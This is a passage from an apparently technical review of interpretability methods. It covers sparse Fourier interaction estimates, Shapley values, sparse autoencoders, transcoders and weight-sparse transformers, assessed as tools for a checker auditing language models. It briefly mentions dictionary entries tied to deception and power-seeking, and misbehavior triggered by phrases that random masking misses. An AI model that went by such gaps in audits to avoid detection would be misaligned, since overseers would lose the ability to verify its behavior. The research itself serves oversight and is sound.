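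Step 4 is a decoding problem. Switching one part at a time would show which parts the character contains, but would take 100 rounds for 100 parts. There are only about 79 million ways to choose up to five parts out of 100, so 27 yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish them. SPEX uses 40, and takes the sets of parts to switch from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The extra answers help when smaller coefficients in the bucket have made some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of parts in the character is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but is guaranteed to identify a five-part interaction only if every sign is right.

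For 100 parts, this adds up to 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls, including the round without a switch. For more than 1,000 parts, it adds up to 43,008. Both totals are far below the roughly ten million queries calculated earlier for a Goldreich-Levin search, but SPEX has no comparable proof that it finds every heavy coefficient. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and warn that the algorithm can fail if the function is not sparse.

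### How well few terms predict the output

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the questions. They split the inputs into sentences for HotpotQA and into words for the reviews and DROP.

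The score is R², the share of the output's variance that the fitted expansion explains on 10,000 new random masks. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table compares SPEX with Banzhaf values, which give each part a separate effect and ignore interactions.

| Task and number of parts | Terms found by SPEX | R², SPEX | R², no interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
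| Reviews, 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A high R² on new masks is direct evidence of sparsity, no matter how the terms were found. By Parseval's identity, R² cannot exceed the share of the variance that the listed Fourier terms account for. So on the longest reviews, an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words, accounted for at least about 71% of the variance.

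A low score is harder to interpret. The missing half of the variance on DROP could be spread over a huge number of tiny coefficients, or include a few large ones that SPEX failed to decode. The sparsity test described earlier could help distinguish these cases. Measuring the combined weight of the 200 largest terms to within 5% would take on the order of 80,000 calls, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

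Both the number of terms and R² fall as the reviews get longer. This is more likely because SPEX finds a smaller share of the terms on long reviews than because the model uses fewer. On the shortest reviews, where R² is close to 1, SPEX used 37% of all possible terms, though many of them may be tiny. An 11-word review has only 2,048 masked versions, fewer than the 16,128 calls in SPEX's budget, so a nearly perfect fit is not surprising.

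The paper reports that, for the longest reviews, the terms found make up less than one in 10³⁰⁰ of those possible. The fraction is this small mostly because 2ⁿ, the number of possible terms, is so large; any list of 82 terms would give a similar fraction.

In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) write that SPEX retains its high faithfulness as inputs grow to thousands of parts. In their results, it keeps its lead over methods without interactions, but its score on reviews falls from 1.00 to 0.71. On HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, an exhaustive fit of all single parts and pairs scored slightly higher than SPEX, at 0.59 against 0.57. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs when there are too many combinations to list.

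### Assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones

Tens of thousands of calls to explain one output is a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, need about a tenth as many because they assume a hierarchy: if an interaction is large, some characters made from fewer of the same parts are large too. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks.

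2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.

3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly.

4. Keep the largest coefficients, and estimate them again from the original data if this improves the predictions. In two of the tasks, about 200 were enough.

Trees suit this assumption because they add one part at a time. A tree easily finds a pair if one of the two parts already has an effect on its own.

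To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. They then removed one part at a time from each of the largest characters and found that, on average, the resulting smaller character was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. However, this measure counts every single-part character as fully hierarchical if the constant term is among the largest. If 60 of 100 characters had one part, the measure could reach 80% with only half of the smaller characters present for the other 40. Neither task used a model that writes text.

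The predictions are better evidence. For an input with 100 parts, ProxySPEX called the model about 1,300 to 5,300 times. Its R², averaged over each dataset, was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear fit without interactions. With so few calls, SPEX was at best competitive with LASSO. The inputs had 60 to 512 parts and came from film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images. The size of the language models is unclear, because the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix names one with 3 billion.

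The assumption can fail, as it does for a parity of five words. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random five-part characters and no smaller ones, and the trees predicted it poorly.

The same method can measure interactions between components of a model. On history questions, Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers at a time of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Heads in the first three layers contributed largely independently to accuracy, while in the last three, interactions accounted for much more of the variance, especially those between heads in the same layer. An assumption of few interactions may therefore suit some layers better than others.

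Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees to masked outputs but avoid ProxySPEX's Fourier expansion. They point out that the computation it requires grows exponentially with tree depth, which forces ProxySPEX to discard terms. ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. For many prompts with up to 25 parts, they could compute the exact interactions by running the model on every mask.

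This is a criticism of ProxySPEX's estimates, not of sparsity, since the rival method also depends on trees that capture the output with few interactions. Thies and colleagues can correct for what the trees miss by estimating the interactions in the remaining error. They recommend this mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, because the noise in the correction for interactions of k parts grows as nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of parts in the input. On long prompts, the correction can make the estimates worse.

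### Counting interactions exactly

Another line of research counts AND interactions. The AND interaction of a set of input parts is the effect that appears only when all of them are visible. To compute it for five parts, researchers run the model on all 32 combinations of those parts, with everything else hidden, and add the outputs with alternating signs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) counts an interaction if its absolute value exceeds a threshold. OR interactions are defined the same way, with hidden and visible exchanged.

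*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) computes every AND and OR interaction for 100 inputs and finds that typically no more than 50 per input are strong. Unlike SPEX's list, this one omits no interactions, but computing them all is possible only for inputs with few parts.

These counts can differ greatly from the number of Fourier terms. A single AND of five parts has 32 Fourier terms, while a parity of five parts has one Fourier term but 31 AND interactions. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion because AND interactions amplify noise. For instance, an error of 0.01 in each of 32 outputs can add up to an error of 0.32 in one interaction.

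There is also a theorem behind the counts. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that a network has few strong AND interactions under three conditions, which *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) restates:

1. Interactions of very many parts have no effect.

2. The average output rises as more parts become visible.

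3. It does not rise too abruptly. If ū(m) is the average change in output when m parts are visible, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ·ū(m) for every smaller m′ and some positive constant p.

A small p means that the network still works with much of its input hidden. For the language models tested, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. With p = 1.5, half of the input parts produce on average at least 35% of the full effect. For a small network trained on parity, p was between 9.9 and 19.7, which lowers the guaranteed share to 0.1% or less. The paper identifies conditions for sparsity but does not guarantee it in every network. The first condition also assumes that the interactions that would be hardest to find are absent.

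### Masked prompts are unusual inputs

All these results describe a model's behavior on prompts that users would almost never send. A random mask hides about half of the words, and the chance that it hides ten or fewer words of a 100-word prompt is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. R² therefore gives almost no information about the original prompt or lightly edited versions of it. The AND interaction of two words is instead computed from prompts in which every other word is hidden.

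Masking could also make a model look simpler than it is. If the model gives much the same answer whenever its input contains dozens of placeholders, its output on randomly masked text may depend on few interactions even if its output on normal text depends on many.

In partial reply, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) argues that networks often have to classify partly hidden inputs, so they learn to use whatever remains visible, and their confidence should stay relatively stable. This is more convincing for photographs, where objects often block one another, than for text with half of its words missing. Stable confidence also doesn't show that the model combines the remaining words in the same way as it does in the full text.

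Tests on more natural prompts give better evidence. Kang and colleagues removed the few parts of the input that SPEX rated most influential. On long inputs, this changed the output more than removing the parts chosen by methods that don't model interactions.

Butler, Kang and colleagues also studied a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a strong interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" with synonyms hardly helped, but they report that replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This evidence for the interaction doesn't depend on replacing words with placeholders, but it comes from only one prompt, and a full test would also replace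 four other words for comparison.

### Shapley values from a single fit

Many users of these methods want one number per part rather than a list of interactions. The most common choice is the Shapley value, or SHAP value, which is the average change in output when a part becomes visible, taken over every order in which the parts could appear. Computing it directly for n parts takes 2ⁿ model calls.

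Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, first fit a sparse Fourier expansion to the model and then calculate the Shapley values from it with an exact formula. For masked prompts, with −1 for a visible part, Kang and colleagues derive the formula

φᵢ = −2 Σ f̂(S)/|S|,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain part i and have an odd number of parts.

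Suppose a score is 1 if two words are both visible and 0 otherwise. If xᵢ is −1 when word i is visible and 1 when it is hidden, the score expands to 1/4 − x₁/4 − x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4, and each word has a Shapley value of 1/2. The x₁x₂ term doesn't affect these values because it contains an even number of variables. If the score were x₁x₂ alone, both Shapley values would be zero, even though the two words completely determine the output. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact to save effort by fitting only the terms with an odd number of variables. Someone checking what a model depends on needs the even terms too.

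Shapley values also predict masked outputs poorly. On the longest reviews, their R² was −17.31, far worse than always predicting the average. They are designed to add up to the output on the full prompt rather than to predict the output on random masks.

Gorji and colleagues' method has an advantage over SPEX for models with a fixed set of inputs. Gorji and colleagues assume these inputs are binary and fit the model as a whole, so a single fit provides Shapley values for every input. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* does something similar for models of biological sequences, including models that predict DNA repair outcomes. For these models, one expansion describes their behavior on all inputs, which is closer to what a checker needs.

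### One prompt at a time

Language models don't have a fixed set of inputs in this sense, because the seventh word of one prompt is unrelated to the seventh word of another. SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore need a new fit for each prompt. Plain sampling needs 3,000 prompts to bound the failure rate at 0.1%. For 100-word prompts, running SPEX on that many would take about 94 million model calls, and ProxySPEX would take between 4 and 16 million.

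Even if each prompt has few large terms, the model as a whole may depend on many. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, show this for models that make decisions from tables of data, such as loan applications. They count how many of an applicant's values have to change to typical ones before the decision changes. The average was below about three for most of the models they trained, including models that were not sparse overall, and the values that mattered could differ between applicants. Using typical values instead of placeholders makes the altered inputs more realistic, but there is no obvious typical word to put in a prompt.

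Different models can also rely on different terms for the same prompt. On the altered trolley problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions, including one between the words "you haven't yet". *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) looks for interactions that several language models share, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses interactions to study how changes in a prompt affect models. Both papers rely on the same sparsity theorem, which covers the masked versions of one input and does not bound the number of interactions across all prompts.

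Masking can only remove words. If a model misbehaves when a particular phrase appears, a fit to a prompt without that phrase can have an R² of 1 and still not reveal the problem.

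## Measuring sparsity inside trained language models

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations while it processes ordinary text and measure how sparse they are, so they don't have to rely on masked prompts. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. In this section, a feature is a feature direction in a layer's activations. An entry is a direction in a learned dictionary, and it may or may not match a feature.

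### How many neurons are active

The figure of 3% active neurons mentioned earlier comes from older transformers with ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero when inactive. Some newer models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H-8B, use the square of a ReLU, which has the same property. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of Nemotron-H-8B's neurons were zero on average, which leaves about 7% active. The share of zeros stayed above 91% in all 256 batches of text. During the training of a model with 162 million parameters, the share started at about 50% and quickly rose to 82%.

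Most current models have no neurons that switch off completely. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design of this kind is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, u and g, and outputs u·SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If g is −5, SiLU(g) is about −0.03 rather than zero, so counting exact zeros would find almost no sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for the largest share of activations that one can set to zero without a meaningful loss of quality. That share depends on how much loss counts as meaningful, so it isn't comparable with the 3% and 7% for ReLU models.

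Even if only 7% of neurons are active, the bounds in the learning theorems are too large to be useful. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 700 would be active on each token. Awasthi and colleagues' degree bound for networks with one hidden layer grows as the eighth power of this number, and 700⁸ is about 6 × 10²². The percentages are also averages over neurons, so a neuron that responds to one token in a million hardly affects them, and random testing could easily miss it.

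### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for sparsity in learned directions. A sparse autoencoder computes a value zⱼ ≥ 0 for each of its M entries from the activation vector x, and then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M + c,

where dⱼ is the direction of entry j and c is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

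|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes activity. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also makes the values too small. If x is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a, the sum (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. When Bal refitted the values in a small autoencoder of this type, keeping the same entries active, the values rose by 22.5%. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping only the k largest values for each token, and their values hardly changed in the same test.

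Researchers usually report three scores. L0 is the average number of active entries per token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared size of the reconstruction residual x − x̂ to the total variance of x. The third score measures how replacing x with x̂ inside the model affects the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The replacement usually raises this loss.

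Papers often convert the third score into a percentage of loss recovered, relative to the loss when the layer's activations are deleted. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, 10 with all activations set to zero and 4 with all of them set to their average. The dictionary then recovers 97.5% of the loss relative to the zero setting and 90% relative to the average. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers use both standards, so their percentages are not comparable. The rise of 0.2 in the loss is easier to interpret, since it means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 18%.

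In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on 500 million tokens of activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In a typical result, one type of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance with 160 entries active per token, about 0.2% of the dictionary.

L0 describes single tokens, not how many entries the layer uses overall. To measure this, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute each entry's share of all activity and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. A thousand equally active entries count as 1,000. If one has half the activity and the rest share the other half equally, the count is about 63. In Pythia-70M, another small language model, the count peaks in the early layers. But the measure gives almost no weight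 to rarely active entries, so a low count does not mean a checker has few features to examine.

### High explained variance and bad predictions

Suppose a layer's activations have a total variance of 100, of which 99 comes from directions that hardly affect the output. The remaining 1 comes from a coordinate that is +1 inside a string opened with a double quote and −1 inside one opened with a single quote. A dictionary that rebuilds everything except this coordinate explains 99% of the variance.

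The original model gives the correct closing quote a probability of 99%. With the reconstruction, later layers receive 0 for the missing coordinate, and the model gives each quote 50%. The loss on this token rises from 0.01 to 0.69. If such a choice comes up once in 200 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.003. A checker who looked at either average would probably miss the problem.

Experiments on trained models have found similar mismatches. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who separated the vector for a concept into a part that strongly affects the model's output and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variance. When the task was to name a member of a category, replacing the first part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials,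 while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. The model is proprietary, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiment.

Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the highest variance in a layer had no effect on the output after the first token. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 entries for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

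### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction residual is often large. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries of up to 33.5 million entries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to a third was missing. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708·M^(−0.317).

This formula gives about 31% for 16,000 entries, 22% for a million, and never less than 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and a different kind of dictionary might do better.

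Engels and colleagues also tested whether the residual is random noise. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the layer's activation vector and scored it on new data. The average R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries and was lower for those with more entries or more active entries. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had large residuals on the same tokens.

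A residual can be predictable without containing undiscovered features. If an autoencoder reconstructed every activation at 90% of its length, the residual would be 10% of the activation and perfectly predictable. But systematic errors are a problem for a checker whatever their cause, because they don't average out over more samples as random noise would.

A sparse dictionary is also badly suited to features that are active on many tokens. An entry active on half of all tokens is penalized 500 times as often as one active on one token in 1,000. In a TopK autoencoder, it takes one of the k places on half of all tokens. Training may therefore leave such a feature in the residual even if it finds the best possible dictionary. Engels and colleagues model activations as a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense part. If they are right, a short list of active entries can't fully describe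 a token, and a sample-based check of the listed entries leaves out the dense part.

### Entries that do not match features

In absorption, an entry for a general concept fails to activate when a more specific entry is active. This can occur even if the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose one feature stands for "animal" and another for "dog", and both have the value 1 whenever the text mentions a dog. With one entry for each feature, a mention of a dog activates two entries and incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "dog" entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone for a penalty of λ. The "animal" entry then activates for every animal except dogs.

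Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" indicated its first letter instead. Deleting that entry lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other entry had an effect above 0.5. In a wider test on first letters, average absorption rates reached about 35% and increased with dictionary size, though the rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

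A checker who samples only inputs on which an entry is active will not discover absorption, because the entry is inactive in the cases it misses. The checker has to sample from inputs that contain the concept.

Splitting is the opposite problem, where several dictionary entries each represent part of what should be one feature. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data with two features, each a cluster of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best two-entry dictionary. A checker therefore can't use the number of entries as the number of features when calculating how many samples to draw.

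Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that autoencoders with too few active entries merge features that often occur together, and that those with too many produce other meaningless mixtures. They argue that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few active entries.

Reconstruction error does not show which number of active entries is right. In Bal's toy network, a TopK autoencoder with 4 active entries recovered all 22 features that the network represented. One with 13 active entries recovered about 11% of them, although its reconstruction error was 34 times smaller.

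Some features may span more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. But the network may instead be compressing several correlated one-dimensional features into a circle.

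A sparse dictionary can only approximate a circle, and it needs many entries to do so closely. Suppose a feature represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and only one entry may be active at once. With 8 evenly spaced entries, the average residual is 5% of the squared length, and with 24 it is 0.6%. Two perpendicular directions used together, with positive and negative values, would leave no residual. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that explained variance kept rising long after there were more entries than dimensions in such a feature. Most dictionaries they tested represented calendar years with separate entries for the last digit and the decade, so the description of one entry covers only a small part of the feature.

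Dictionaries can also change with the random seed. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two dictionaries trained from different seeds and found that 94% of the 3,072 entries in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that reappear across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, though together they covered similar subspaces in each run. A developer and a checker who train separate dictionaries may therefore agree on common features and disagree on rare ones. If the developer is the prover in a protocol, they have to send the dictionary as well as the list of entries.

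### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can detect wrong dictionary entries. They first made artificial data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Each feature was active with a probability between about 3 in a million and 6%. The dictionaries had the correct number of entries and a target of 20 active at once. The dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the TopK type recovered 43%.

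Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well without learning the others. Such a dictionary would be least useful for rare features, which are the ones a checker most needs it for.

For Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what training could change in the autoencoders. The two columns of scores are for different types of autoencoder. Both use layer 12, mostly with 160 active entries per token.

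| Restriction during training | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Each entry's direction stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Entries' directions stay fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder's directions stay fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether researchers can use the entries to change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A language model also used descriptions of the entries to predict which texts activate them. It was right 90% of the time for ordinary dictionaries and 88% for those that stayed near their random start.

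Korznikov and colleagues required each entry to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is a loose constraint. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature u. The combination 0.8r + 0.6u meets the requirement and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so training can still turn each entry a long way toward a real feature. Dictionaries with fixed directions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, although at one setting they matched trained ones in a test of predicting a concept from a single entry.

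Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers trained on chess games, where researchers know the state of the board. Dictionaries for a trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a model with random weights. Simple linear probes scored 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

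Bal also compared a published dictionary for GPT-2 small with linear probes for 83 concepts. Only 7 had a matching entry, even by a low standard of similarity, and one of those entries did not activate when its concept was present. A few entries were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The concepts came from one researcher's list and the test covered one layer, so the exact rates mean little for other models.

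### Simple probes, and uses that don't need a full dictionary

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, they should help detect a concept when labeled examples are few or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in all four situations, although autoencoders did better on some datasets. Adding autoencoder-based methods to a set of other methods did not reliably improve the results.

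Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Five supervised methods detected concepts better than autoencoder entries did. They scored steering, which means changing activations to change the output, on a scale from 0 to 2 that also accounts for fluency and how well the output follows instructions. Prompting scored 0.894, the simplest supervised direction 0.239 and autoencoders 0.165. Part of this gap comes from how the entries were chosen. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to choose them, steering did nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting.

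For a named concept, a checker should therefore start with a probe and test it on labeled samples. A dictionary is mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found dictionary entries that seemed to respond to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. These were selected successes, and the researchers did not measure how often the entries detected each concept when it was present.

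Sometimes a person only needs to recognize a few entries. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They found 67 entries in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier, and a person removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76% on balanced data, while removing 55 random entries had no effect. Retraining the classifier raised that group's accuracy to 89%, close to the 92% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data. Ordinary labeled tests confirm the improvement, so it doesn't depend on having a complete dictionary.

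In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48%, and suppressing a single entry related to refusal raised it to 93%. This result is evidence that the entry affects the behavior, but it does not rule out other causes of refusal or side effects on other prompts.

Newer dictionaries fix some of the known problems. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained so that the first part of the dictionary gives a good reconstruction on its own, which helps general concepts keep their own entries. In a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, they led on five of eight measures and were the only type for which absorption did not get worse in larger dictionaries. In a later audit, Chanin advised against using two of the eight measures, because their scores can fall as training continues and because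 the true features scored lower on one of them than some trained dictionaries did.

### Replacing several layers at once

Researchers follow a computation from layer to layer by replacing several layers with transcoders, which are sparse models trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Each transcoder leaves its own residual, so later layers receive slightly wrong inputs. In the nested majority, a similar process turned small errors into large ones.

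Researchers often prevent this by running the original model on a given prompt, recording what each transcoder misses, and adding it back as a fixed vector called an error node. The combined model then reproduces the original output exactly. They also hold attention fixed, so the explanation doesn't cover how the model computes which tokens to attend to.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the explanation depends on error nodes in an 18-layer model. Their replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output, weighted by strength, that follows paths without an error node. The score was 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer, as Shi and colleagues report, and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write directly to all later layers. With cross-layer transcoders, the other 39% of the influence passed through error nodes, which represent parts of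 the computation that nobody has explained.

Most of this improvement may come from shorter paths. The average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If each step had the same chance of avoiding an error node, that chance would be about 76% for a score of 0.37 over 3.7 steps. At that rate, shortening the path to 2.3 steps would by itself raise the score to about 0.54.

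Marks and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder entries could explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But removing the error nodes from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit accounts for the whole behavior.

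An exact match on one prompt isn't evidence of a match on another, because the error nodes come from running the original model on a specific prompt, and each new prompt needs its own. Without them, the replacement is an approximation, and the checker has to measure its errors on random samples, as with any other model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers also judged that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

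### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Researchers can also train a model so that its parts are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

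Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely reduced performance on that task.

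The circuit for quotes has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that the average shrinks as a list gets longer, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. The full model made these mistakes when they tested it, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

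A checker could use this kind of explanation to choose test inputs. Long nested lists may be too rare for a random sample to reveal the failure, but a checker who understood the circuit would know to test them. The explanation predicted a failure on new inputs, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a good reconstruction. The explanation covers only this task, though, and some parts of the circuits also had other roles in ordinary text.

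Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Using larger models improved both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

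Sparse models may still help explain existing ones. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other type.

Other researchers try to break an ordinary model's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model with 67 million parameters. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even when the number available varied eightfold, so splitting seems to be less of a problem. But a search for harmful combinations found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed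 the output drastically, and random removals could easily miss such sets.

### Reading individual weights

The circuits of Gao and colleagues explain selected tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a clear role across all text. They set each sampled weight to zero separately and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then tried to describe those places with up to 100 short programs, for example "the current token is *import* or *from*".

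To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. A description had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of all tokens, and restoring the weight only in the other places could recover no more than 25%.

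The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

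Testing descriptions only on the text that produced them made ordinary models look much more interpretable than they were. In Pythia-70M, a checker who did this would have accepted 12% of the weights, almost all of them wrongly by the strictest standard. The abstract's range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, is higher than the table's rates under the strictest standard.

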